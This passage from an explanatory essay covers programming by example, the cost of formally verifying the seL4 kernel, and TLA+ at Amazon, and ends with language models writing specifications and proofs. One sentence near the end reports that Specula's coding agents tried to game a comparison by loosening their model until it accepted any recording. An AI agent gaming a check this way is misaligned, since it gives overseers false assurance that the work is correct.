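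| Needed all five examples | 72 | 4 |

The real gain may be larger than the averages show, because each task's count was capped at five examples. But "learned" here means that the program matched the five available examples, so it could still have gotten a sixth row wrong.

The ranking acts as a *prior*, a set of expectations about what people probably want, formed before the user gives any examples. It came from earlier users' tasks and from the engineers who decided which clues to measure. Gulwani and Jain's *Programming by Examples* reports that, on 640 tasks, a learned ranking put a correct program first 65 percent of the time after one example. A simple rule that preferred short programs with few constants did so 44 percent of the time after one example and 72 percent after two. Starting from the simple rule, adding a second example to the specification therefore raised the success rate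 slightly more than switching to the better prior did.

Some errors remained after Ellis and Gulwani improved the prior further. PROSE had turned "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver" after a user typed "Dr. Rebecca", because it took the "r" in "Dr." from the start of "Rebecca". Ellis and Gulwani added clues about how a program runs, such as whether it copies the same letter twice, and about whether its outputs look alike. On string tasks outside its training set, their system got every row right 83.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for PROSE, which engineers had tuned on those same tasks. The system had only one example for nine tasks in ten.

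Building such a prior by hand takes a lot of expert time. In *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time*, Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues (2019) put the tuning of the ranking in Microsoft's products at two expert-years. At 160 hours a month, that is 3,840 hours, about four times the estimate for Amphion's axioms with two people. But Flash Fill has millions of users, and if a million of them each saved fourteen seconds, the total would match the time spent on tuning, though it would not cover the rest of the engineering. Flash Fill therefore reduced the specification problem considerably for common tasks, because the user types only one cell and Microsoft's work to supply what the user leaves unspecified is tiny per user.

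People who want something unusual benefit less. Suppose a column contains "Missing page numbers, 1993" and "64-67, 1995", and the user types "1993" beside the first entry. Ellis and Gulwani's ranking prefers to extract the years, because a person is more likely to want a column of years than a mixture of years and page numbers. Someone who wanted the first number in each row would get 1995 instead of 64. They can correct this with another example, since Flash Fill discards any program that contradicts one. But they have to notice the mistake first, and they may have to rule out several higher-ranked programs before Flash Fill reaches the one they want. More examples won't help if Flash Fill's language cannot express what they want.

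Gulwani and Jain suggest learning a separate ranking for each user or organisation, so that a European office gets dates in European format. This would help people whose habits are unusual but consistent, though it would do little for someone who wants something odd just once.

### Letting users browse or answer questions

A tool can also show users that their examples are ambiguous. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways of doing this in FlashProg, which extracts data from text files. The user highlights a few items, such as phone numbers, and FlashProg infers a rule for finding the rest.

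Microsoft first tried displaying the raw program in a product related to Flash Fill, and one expert user replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." FlashProg later let users browse the candidate programs. It described its top choice in English and offered alternatives for each part.

The other version asked questions. FlashProg ran its top program and up to ten alternatives on the user's own file, found a place where their results differed, and asked which text it should highlight there, if any. Such a place is a *distinguishing input*, an input on which programs that fit all the examples so far give different outputs. In the bracket example, "[CPT-115]" is one and "[CPT-00340" is not, since both programs in the table give the same result for it. Each answer becomes a new example and rules out at least one candidate. (TiCoder later used the same idea to check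 code from language models.)

Mayer and colleagues recruited 29 people aged 19 to 34, nearly all with some programming experience. Each extracted data from three files: a list of banks, Amazon search results for chairs, and a log from a biology experiment. Everyone worked through the files in the same order, using the basic interface for one, the browser for another and the questions for the third. The researchers varied which interface went with which file. They counted errors at 31 places they had chosen in advance as needing attention, and did not tell participants about their mistakes.

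People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic interface (*p* = 0.01). They also made fewer with the browser, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Neither feature significantly changed how long they took. On a usefulness scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the questions 5.4 on average and the browser 4.2. When the features were available, 27 people used the questions but only 13 opened the browser.

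More than 50 other people started the study and gave up before the end, so the ratings come from the more patient users. The preference for questions still makes sense, because browsing programs requires a user to understand a rule and imagine where it might fail, while answering a question only requires them to recognise the right answer on their own data. The auditor choosing between two lists would have the same advantage. The questions did not make people significantly more willing to trust the program on other files, which was sensible, because they had only checked it on the current one. FlashProg also shows at most ten alternatives, so an unusual user's intended answer might never appear, and the user would then have to highlight it by hand.

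### What happens when people choose the examples

Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, tested how well people do without such help. They asked 39 people to teach a computer six simple list operations, such as finding the largest number or checking whether a list is sorted, by giving up to ten examples of each without feedback. They then gave the examples to five program synthesis systems and kept the best score, so a failure meant that all five had failed.

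A researcher who knew how the systems worked wrote examples that led at least one system to a perfect program for every operation. The participants' examples often did not. For the sorting check, none of the 14 participants without a computer science background and only 3 of the 25 with one gave examples that produced a perfect program. Overall, participants' examples were no better than randomly generated ones and sometimes worse.

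Some participants had misunderstood the task. Asked to remove the first *k* elements of a list, one gave examples that kept only those elements. Others made slips, such as giving 59 as the largest number in a list that contained 68. But removing the wrong examples did not solve the problem, because many correct sets were too simple. One person illustrated "last element" with two lists of four numbers, and a system learned to return the fourth element. Another gave four correct examples of the sorting check:

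- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is sorted;
- 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 is sorted;
- 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 is not sorted;
- 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 is not sorted.

From four examples, a system inferred that a list is sorted if its second number is at least as large as its first. The rule fits all four, but an example showing that 1, 2, 0 is not sorted would have ruled it out. Giving more examples did not solve the problem. For the task of finding the largest number in a list, participants gave between six and seven examples on average, while the researcher gave three, two of which used lists of twelve or more numbers.

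Hocquette and colleagues' result shows most clearly that examples which suffice for one learner can be inadequate for another. Another person would probably guess "sorted" from those four lists, because the two people would have much the same prior. Hocquette and colleagues also did not tell participants what kind of system would learn from their examples, and the one language model they tested was small, so it would be unfair to conclude that people are simply bad teachers.

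### Two theorems about learning from examples

People sometimes cite two mathematical results as proof that examples can never convey what someone wants. Both are narrower than that.

E. Mark Gold proved the earlier one in 1967. In his model, a language is a set of strings. A learner receives only strings from the language, one at a time and in any order, and every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a grammar. It succeeds if, after finitely many strings, its guess is correct and never changes again. Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

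The proof constructs a sequence of examples that makes the learner fail. The sequence repeats one string from the infinite language until the learner guesses the language that contains only that string, which it must eventually do, or it would fail on that finite language. The sequence then adds a second string and repeats the two until the learner guesses the language that contains just those. Continuing like this presents every string of the infinite language, but the learner keeps changing its guess forever. Johnson (2004) notes that people often treat the theorem as a precise version of the argument that children must have an innate ability specific to language, although they disagree about what it shows.

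The theorem does not apply to Flash Fill, because Flash Fill's examples include negative information. The pair "Roger" and "Mr. Roger" rules out every other output for "Roger". Suppose a learner has a list of programs that always finish running, and the right one is on it. If the learner always guesses the first program that fits all the pairs so far, it will eventually settle on the right one, because each wrong program earlier in the list will fail to fit some pair. However, the user cannot tell when that has happened.

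Gold's theorem is closer to FlashProg's task. A user who only highlights wanted items gives positive examples, which never contradict a rule that highlights too much. FlashProg therefore lets users mark wrong results as well. Even without such marks, the theorem would not make extraction impossible in practice. FlashProg searches a restricted set of rules, its users do not present examples in the most misleading order, and it can be useful without being certain to succeed.

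The other result is from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which describes a person by a reward function, representing what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, including mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a record of what someone would do in every situation is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. For example, the same actions could come from a perfectly rational person pursuing what they want, or from someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it.

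Preferring simple explanations does not solve this. Any explanation of the behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The two strange explanations above add only a few fixed instructions to that description, so they are longer than the simplest explanation by at most a constant, and simplicity is not a good reason to reject them.

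Flash Fill mostly avoids this problem, because it only has to predict what the user would type in the next cell. It needs to separate what the user wants from the user's mistakes only when an example is wrong. If someone gives 59 as the largest number in a list that contains 68, the example alone can't show whether they slipped or wanted something else. Gulwani's prototype could report a likely mistake when most of the examples were right, but it relied on the assumption that users make few errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some such assumption has to come from outside the behaviour, but not that good assumptions are hard to find or that a system with good ones will guess badly.

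### Language models as a prior

Large language models have a much broader prior than Microsoft's engineers could build by hand, and they can write programs in general-purpose languages such as Python. They did not immediately replace the specialised tools. Li and Ellis reported in 2024 that language models did substantially worse at programming by example than hand-built systems, and that extra training improved the models but left them weak on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

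*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely each program is before it sees any examples. Each example then rules out the programs that contradict it, and the system chooses the next question to learn as much as possible from the answer. In the bracket example, suppose a third candidate returns "[CPT-00350]" for every row. Asking about "[CPT-00340" would only separate this candidate from the other two, while asking about "[CPT-115]" would separate all three. On CodeARC, a benchmark where a system must work out a hidden program by querying it, this method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model working alone, with up to 10.5 fewer examples. However, the hidden program always answers correctly, unlike the participants in Hocquette and colleagues' study.

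*Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) uses a language model to answer questions in the user's place. It notes that most earlier work assumed enough examples to determine a single program. When there are too few, its method picks inputs on which the candidate programs disagree, has the model predict the right output, and discards the programs that give a different one. For the column of codes, a model would very likely choose "[CPT-115]" over "[CPT-115]]" and save the user a question. But someone who wanted the first number from "64-67, 1995" would be worse off than with FlashProg, because the model would probably answer "1995" and they would never see the question.

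## The seL4 kernel: what a complete formal specification costs

Flash Fill users can leave most of what they want unstated, because a wrong guess usually spoils only a few rows of a spreadsheet. A fault in an operating system's *kernel*, the part with unrestricted access to the hardware, can undermine every program on the machine. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished proving that a kernel called seL4 satisfies a formal specification of its behaviour. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote in *seL4* that, as far as they knew, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

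The team also estimated how much effort went into the specification and how much into the proof. A machine that writes proofs would save little if most of the effort went into the specification, but if most went into the proof, it would remove most of the effort and leave people with a fairly short document to get right.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

seL4 is a *microkernel*, which means that it does only a few basic jobs, such as switching between programs, passing messages between them and controlling which memory each may use. Everything else, including the software that runs printers and disks, works outside it as ordinary programs. This kept seL4 down to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is small for a kernel but very large for a proof.

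The team described the kernel at three levels of detail:

- The *abstract specification* defines what each operation does, but not how.
- The *executable model* adds the algorithms and data structures. The team wrote it in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it for Isabelle/HOL, the software that checked the proofs.
- The C code is the kernel that actually runs. The team wrote it by hand, mainly for speed.

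The scheduler, which decides what the processor works on next, shows the difference. It chooses among *threads*, sequences of instructions that the processor can pause and resume. The abstract specification needs only a few lines to state that the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable model searches one queue per priority level, from highest to lowest, and takes the first ready thread it finds. The C code implements the queues with arrays and pointers.

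One description *refines* another if it can do only what the other allows. The abstract scheduler can pick any ready thread, and the model's scheduler picks the one with the highest priority, so the model's scheduler refines the abstract one. To prove refinement for the whole kernel, the team defined when a state of one description matches a state of the other. For instance, the record of which access rights derive from which is a tree in the abstract specification and a linked list in the model, and the two match when the list encodes the tree. The team then proved that if two states match and the more detailed kernel takes a step, the abstract kernel can take a step that makes the states match again. So no sequence of steps, however long, can lead the detailed kernel to do something the abstract one forbids.

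The seL4 team proved that the model refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the model, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The proof allows for any behaviour by programs running on the kernel, including deliberate attacks. It also shows that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

### Where the person-years went

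*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2014) breaks down the effort as follows. Most of the figures are rough estimates, and the line counts date from 2009.

| Part | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Executable model | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 2 person-years, plus 3 person-months to set up the translation |
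| C code | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
| Proof that the model refines the specification | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
| Proof that the C code refines the model | 55,000 lines | Just under 3 person-years |
| General proof tools and libraries | Not counted separately | 9 person-years |

The abstract specification took about 1.5 percent of the total 22.7 person-years, and the two proofs took about 33 times as much work as the specification. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the 200,000 lines of proof script would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages. At the same number of lines per page, the abstract specification would fill about 86.

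Four months probably understates the work of deciding what the kernel should do. The team did much of that work while writing the Haskell version, which could run real programs on simulated hardware before the C code existed. It gave the designers the kind of trial system that Parnas thought people often need before they can settle their requirements. But even if all the work on the Haskell version counts as specification, the total is about 2.6 person-years, or 11 percent, while the proofs and tools still account for 88 percent.

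A large part of the proof effort went into *invariants*, statements that must hold before and after every kernel operation. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80 percent of the effort of linking the model to the abstract specification. Somebody had to devise them, as with the specification, but a false invariant only makes the proof fail, whereas a mistake in the abstract specification can survive a successful proof. Letting a machine guess invariants is therefore much safer than letting it guess what the kernel should do.

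The specification took much less work than the proof, but it also contained many mistakes that went unnoticed until the proof exposed them. During the first refinement proof, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the Haskell model. About half of the changes fixed errors, and the rest made the proof easier. NICTA (2009) counted about 150 bugs in the specification alone, or roughly one for every 33 lines. The proof could expose them because the specification and the model were written partly independently. Where the two disagreed, at least one was wrong, and the team had to work out which.

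Proof also made the design harder to change. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and build, and about a week to verify. Another change, which gave programs a faster way to reply to messages, affected less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke many of the invariants. Automatic proof would help with the specification here, since a team could try a different design without spending a person-year repairing the proof.

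### What the theorem leaves out

The 2009 theorem assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. The team later spent about two person-years checking the compiled program against the C code, so they no longer had to trust the compiler. They had also tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, but the verified kernel crashed when compiled with it. This happened because the instructions for putting together the final program relied on behavior of the old compiler that the C standard does not guarantee.

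The hardware assumptions can also be wrong. In the team's hardware model, a device cannot interrupt the processor while the kernel has blocked its signals, but one of their development boards often produced spurious interrupts. According to the model, code to handle them would never run, so a programmer who trusted the model could delete it. Klein and colleagues note that they can change the model to include such faults, but somebody first has to notice them.

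For many users, the specification's most important omission is time. The team proved that every kernel call eventually finishes, but a call that took a week would still satisfy the specification. In a separate analysis, they first estimated that the kernel could take around one second to respond to an urgent signal in the worst case. Such a delay matters in medical implants and aircraft, which were among the uses they had in mind. They then redesigned parts of the kernel, which reduced the guaranteed limit to 481 microseconds. Verifying the new scheduler took nine person-months.

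The abstract specification deliberately left choices open, such as which thread to run next, so that programmers could decide later. Such choices can leak secrets. Suppose a specification lets an operation set a visible value to either 0 or 1. An implementation that sets it to 0 when a secret bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise, satisfies the specification but reveals the secret. Before the team could prove that seL4 keeps information confidential, they had to replace every such visible choice with a definite rule and repair the existing proofs. This took 18.5 person-months, more than four times as long as writing the original specification. The resulting proof still covers little of what a program could learn by measuring how long operations take.

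So although the specification covered every kernel call, it was incomplete for anyone who also needed deadlines met or data kept secret. Klein and colleagues address this by proving further, simpler statements about the specification itself. One is that no program can change data without permission. Proving this, along with a limit on how programs can gain new permissions, took 7.4 person-months. A customer can judge that statement much more easily than 86 pages of logic, though somebody still has to write down which program should have which permissions.

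### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

seL4's developers were unusually frank about their assumptions, but an outside search for errors is better evidence. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, and each came with a machine-checked proof. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code and specifications, and ran tests that duplicated or reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. They also checked whether bugs from one system, or from similar unverified software, appeared in the others.

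They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the theorem prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported success |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require servers to ignore repeated requests |
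| The protocols that coordinate the servers | 0 | None |

All eleven bugs in the connecting code came from a mismatch between what the verified part assumed and what the connecting code did. Thirteen of the sixteen bugs therefore involved a wrong assumption or a faulty specification. The absence of protocol bugs is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers found 12 protocol bugs reported in a single year across four widely used but unverified systems. Those systems were larger and had many more users to report problems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that proof removed the kind of error it was supposed to remove.

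The IronFleet case resembles the auditor's ambiguous request. A client that gets no reply resends its request, so a server that doesn't detect repeats may add to a counter twice. IronFleet's code did detect them. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the consistency property they had proved did not include handling repeats. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

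Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool to look for such gaps. It randomly changes developer-selected parts of a program and reports the changes that still pass verification. It needed 18 attempts on average to disable the handling of repeats in one IronFleet function, and about 8,000 in another. A computer can therefore do much of the work of finding requirements missing from a specification. A person still has to judge whether a missing requirement matters, and in this case the experts disagreed.

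### AI that writes the proofs

Language models now write many of the proofs that took seL4's team so long. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on existing seL4 proofs and small enough for a company to run on its own computers. The model proved 37 percent of 660 other seL4 theorems with up to five attempts at each, and 52 percent with up to 256. The best earlier result was 27 percent, by GPT-4 on a different selection of seL4 theorems. Isabelle rejects invalid proofs automatically, so failed attempts use computing time but not an expert's time. However, raising the limit from five attempts to 256 added fewer than a hundred theorems.

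The trained model did worse on theorems linking the C code to the kernel's formal model, proving 13 of 46. For each theorem, the researchers also gave it the definitions and smaller results that the human proof had used, and finding those is a good part of an expert's job. On a subset of 105 theorems, it proved 57 with this help and 24 without it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small language model suggests one proof step at a time. Isabelle carries out each step, other tools discard steps that lead to something demonstrably false, and a conventional prover tries to finish the proof if the search stalls. The system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. An earlier project had proved only 88 of the benchmark's 1,077 test theorems. When experts worked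 with the new system, their proof-writing effort fell by 71 percent on average.

If the same reduction applied to all eleven person-years of seL4's proofs, about 3.2 would remain, still almost ten times the four months spent on the abstract specification. The estimate may be too optimistic for a new kernel, because both models learned from existing human-written seL4 proofs and the experiments started from theorems people had already stated. But general-purpose models have since become much better at machine-checked proof, particularly in pure mathematics, so the success rates from early 2026 are probably out of date.

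Both studies measured savings only in proof effort. He and colleagues say that writing precise specifications also takes immense human effort, but their system leaves that work to people. If proofs and proof tools took no effort to produce, a project like seL4 would still need about 2.7 of its 22.7 person-years, nearly all of it for design and for specifying what the kernel should do.

A team that also had AI write the model and the C code from the specification would save more, but it would lose the comparison that exposed many of seL4's specification errors. If the AI copied a mistake from the specification into the code, it could still prove, correctly, that the two agreed. The team would need another way to find these mistakes, such as proving simple statements about the specification, testing what it doesn't require, or having someone independently write a second description.

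## Amazon and TLA+: who adopts specification languages

Few companies would spend 22.7 person-years on 8,700 lines of C, as the seL4 team did. It takes less work to write a formal specification of the design alone and have a computer search it for mistakes, without proving anything about the code. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, have done this since 2011 with a language called TLA+. Even this kind of specification remains unusual in industry. This may be because people find it too hard to say what they want, as the old objection predicts, but there are at least three other explanations.

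### A lock in TLA+

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed TLA+, which engineers mostly use for systems in which several things happen at once. Suppose two processes, A and B, update the same bank balance. If both do so at the same moment, one may overwrite the other's change, so each must take a lock first. A small specification of this system needs three variables: `lock`, which is "free" or "held", and `a` and `b`, which record whether each process is "in" or "out" of the part of the program that changes the balance. A prime marks a variable's value after a step, and the symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

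```
Init   ≜  lock = "free" ∧ a = "out" ∧ b = "out"
EnterA ≜  a = "out" ∧ lock = "free" ∧ a' = "in" ∧ lock' = "held" ∧ b' = b
LeaveA ≜  a = "in" ∧ a' = "out" ∧ lock' = "free" ∧ b' = b
Next   ≜  EnterA ∨ LeaveA ∨ EnterB ∨ LeaveB
Safe   ≜  ¬(a = "in" ∧ b = "in")
```

`Init` is the starting state. In `EnterA`, A may enter if it is out and the lock is free. Afterwards, A is in, the lock is held and B has not moved. B's two steps are the same with `a` and `b` swapped. `Next` lists every step the system can take. `Safe` is the invariant that the two processes must never both be in.

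A *model checker* tests such an invariant by exhaustive search. TLC, the usual one for TLA+, begins at `Init`, tries every possible step, checks `Safe` in each new state it reaches, and stops when there are no new states. This lock has three reachable states (both out, only A in, only B in), and `Safe` holds in all of them.

Now suppose that a programmer builds the lock so that checking whether it is free and taking it are separate steps. TLC would report this sequence:

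1. A sees that the lock is free.
2. B sees that the lock is free.
3. A takes the lock and enters.
4. B takes the lock and enters.

An ordinary test might run the program thousands of times without hitting this order of events. TLC tries every order, but only for the system someone describes to it, so a mistake that needs three processes would not show up here.

`Safe` is also incomplete. It is a *safety* property, which states what must never happen, so a lock that never opens would satisfy it. Even the correct lock lets A take it again every time A releases it, while B waits forever. To rule that out, somebody has to add a *liveness* property, which states that something must eventually happen.

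### From DynamoDB to the rest of Amazon

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) traces the effort to Chris Newcombe, who had designed or reviewed systems and was dissatisfied with their quality. AWS could already detect many faults in running systems and recover from them, but recovery doesn't help once a bug has permanently destroyed a customer's data. Newcombe recommended TLA+ to colleagues, who had almost no time for it until a pressing need arose.

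That need arose with DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath had designed the copying mechanism, tested it against simulated network failures and written informal proofs that turned up several bugs. Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. Running on ten machines, TLC found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug.

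Newcombe and colleagues list what other teams found:

| System | Part specified | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
| S3 | Moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first fix |
| DynamoDB | Copying data and tracking group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
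| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Copying data and changing the set of servers | 318 | 1 bug; confirmed that an aggressive optimization was safe |

The six specifications total about 3,000 lines, fewer than seL4's abstract specification, and they needed no hand-written proofs. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (the 2015 version) reports that engineers from entry level up got useful results within two to three weeks, some of them working evenings and weekends. One engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds and showed that the fix the team had already designed and reviewed didn't work.

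TLC had therefore taken over the search for rare sequences of events, which people do poorly. People still had to state the design, the properties it must have, and everything that could go wrong in its environment, such as disk errors and operator mistakes. TLC missed the liveness bug in the lock manager because nobody had set it to check liveness.

A wrong assumption about a design's surroundings can be just as harmful. The TLA+ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* describes how Intel used the language in chip design. In the areas that Intel's engineers had checked before writing the detailed hardware description, only one bug in the chip's internal design reached finished silicon. They missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected circuitry would never interact with certain protocols.

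Amazon did not use TLA+ to predict prolonged slowdowns. If a server pauses briefly, its clients may time out and retry, which adds to its load and slows it further. Requests may still finish eventually, so a liveness property can hold even while the service is effectively down for customers. An engineer could write a limit on response time in TLA+, but Amazon's disks and networks don't guarantee one. Amazon also wanted to rule out only long slowdowns, not very short ones. The engineers could describe what they wanted fairly well, so the main obstacle was predicting how the system would behave.

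### A more familiar language, and lighter checks

A decade later, Brooker and Desai (2025) reported in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* that as AWS expanded beyond its first teams, many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. The earlier figure of two to three weeks was probably lower because several of the first users had taken up TLA+ on their own initiative.

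AWS found an alternative in P, an existing language it has developed further since 2019. An engineer using P describes a system as state machines that send each other messages, which is close to how Amazon's programmers already think about their services. The teams behind S3, DynamoDB and several other major products now use it. When S3's engineers changed the service so that reading a file straight after saving it always returns the new version, they used P to check the design.

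AWS also adopted methods that check less but fit more easily into ordinary programming. In *property-based testing*, an engineer states a property and the computer generates inputs that might violate it. In *deterministic simulation*, a distributed system runs inside a simulator that controls the timing of every message and failure, so engineers can replay a rare sequence of events.

Some of these methods need very little new specification. When AWS built a version of its Aurora database that splits data across machines, engineers ran huge numbers of random queries on both the new version and the ordinary version and compared the results. The ordinary version served as the specification, so nobody had to define the right answer to each query. This works only when an earlier system already does what people want, and it would not catch any mistake that both versions share.

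### Z, VDM, B and the surveys

Several related specification languages predate TLA+. Z, developed at Oxford, describes a system's states and operations using set theory. VDM, developed at IBM's Vienna laboratory in the 1970s, defines each operation by what must be true before and after it. The B method goes further by refining a specification into code, with a proof at each step. Engineers used B for the safety-critical software of the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998.

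Successes like this did not make formal methods common. In *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues reviewed 62 industrial projects from the 25 years up to 2009. They found that formal methods were used in many fields and that the tools had steadily improved, but that getting from a first use to a second remained a significant challenge. This suggests that lack of awareness was not the only obstacle to adoption.

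Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, asked 130 specialists about the impact on industrial software development. Only 3 percent called it a success, 64 percent called it a partial success, and 29 percent a partial failure. The specialists could choose up to twelve factors that held back adoption, including these:

| Limiting factor | Share choosing it |
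|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools are limited and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Poor fit with the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| Steep learning curve | 63.8% |
| Companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| Too costly, with no immediate benefit that companies can see | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

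*Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024), a more recent overview, has authors from AWS, ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, and CLEARSY, which develops tools for the B method. Mistakes in these companies' fields can be extremely expensive or dangerous.

### Why most programmers write no formal specifications

Hard notation and poor tools are the best-supported explanations for low adoption. The specialists surveyed by Garavel and colleagues ranked training and tools near the top of the obstacles, and AWS turned to P largely because many engineers struggled with TLA+. Amphion had dealt with the same barrier by letting planetary scientists draw diagrams. But if AWS engineers could learn TLA+ in a few weeks, notation alone shouldn't stop a determined company from adopting a specification language.

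Code and specifications also stop matching over time. Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the code matches the design, and in 2015 AWS's answer was "we do not know". The seL4 team proved that its code matched its specification, but this took far more work. In 2023, AWS built PObserve, a tool that checks logs from running systems against the behaviour a P specification allows. It can catch only mismatches that appear in the logs, but it gives engineers a reason to keep the specification up to date.

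Another plausible explanation is that the effort isn't worthwhile for most software. A bug that loses data in S3 could hurt many customers, whereas a bug in an office's holiday calendar may cause only minor inconvenience. The specialists surveyed by Garavel and colleagues mostly disagreed with the economic argument: 74 percent thought formal methods paid off immediately or in the medium to long term, and only 2 percent saw no return. However, these specialists have built careers on formal methods, so their optimism should carry less weight. The kinds of company that adopted the methods seem to be better evidence, and they fit the economic explanation well.

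Only the remaining explanation, that people find it hard to state what they want, supports the old objection. Garavel and colleagues did not list it as a factor. Specialists could add their own factors, but most of their comments repeated ones already listed. But elsewhere in the survey, nineteen comments said the methods were ready only in certain fields, particularly those with high safety standards "where requirements are well understood". Amazon's storage services fit that description, since "never lose data that a customer has saved" is one line long and applies to almost any storage system. No comparable line covers everything that Rich and Waters's bank wanted from a cash machine.

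High stakes and clear requirements therefore tend to occur together, so the adoption record can't separate their effects. Notation, tools, drift and cost could explain most of the low adoption without the old objection. AI allows a better test because a system that writes TLA+ cheaply removes much of the trouble with notation and cost.

### When AI writes the TLA+

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models, none newer than late 2025, to write TLA+ specifications of 100 systems from English descriptions averaging about 90 words, then ran TLC on the results. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ 87 percent of the time, but only 16 percent of its specifications passed. Most failures by the three strongest models came from mismatched names. In one example, a model called its main formula `Spec`, but the configuration file for TLC, which the models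 had not seen, used `HC`. When the researchers supplied the names, the best score rose to 26 percent, so part of the apparent incompetence came from an underspecified request.

Of the 30 specifications from the three strongest models that passed without this help, 18 passed trivially. Nine never left their starting state, and another nine checked only that variables held values of the right type. A person who saw only TLC's verdict would have accepted all 18.

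Another problem is that a model asked to specify an existing program may describe the textbook design instead. SIGOPS's May 2026 article *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes asking Claude to specify etcd, a data store whose servers use a published method called Raft to agree with one another. Claude produced something close to the specification in the original Raft paper, with very little about etcd itself. In another case, a model specified how servers in a system called ZooKeeper elect a leader. It kept every vote a server had cast, as textbooks often do, whereas ZooKeeper's code replaces a server's old vote with its new one. Across eleven systems, leading models wrote nearly perfect syntax but averaged about 46 percent on matching the code's behaviour and 41 percent on satisfying the required properties. As with Flash Fill, a strong prior helped with the usual case but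 misled the model when the code differed from it.

The same research team then built an agent system that can correct many of these mistakes, described in *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026). Its coding agents read a program and write both a TLA+ model of what it does and invariants for what it should do. They compare the model with recordings of the running program, use TLC to look for violations, and try to reproduce each violation in the real code. Without the recordings, an agent could model the textbook version of an algorithm instead of the program. Agents also tried to game the comparison by loosening the model until it accepted any recording, and the TLC check guards against this.

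Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems. The researchers reported 89 of them, and the systems' developers had confirmed 68 by July 2026. A typical system took under four hours and $57 of computing, while the researchers' earlier hand-written specifications had taken months. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same Claude model found two on its own and three with standard TLA+ tools. Notation was no longer the barrier, and feedback from the program accounted for most of the improvement.

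Specula's agents had to correct their invariants for 36 of the 48 systems. For a network link with two gateways, an agent assumed that both could never be on standby at once. TLC found a legitimate exception, the agent revised the rule, and this happened four times before the rule was right. But only 17 percent of the mistakes that this checking caught were in invariants, where the agents had to work out what the program was for, compared with 61 percent in the models of what the code does. That is evidence against the old objection, although this process can't reveal an important property that no agent thought to write down.

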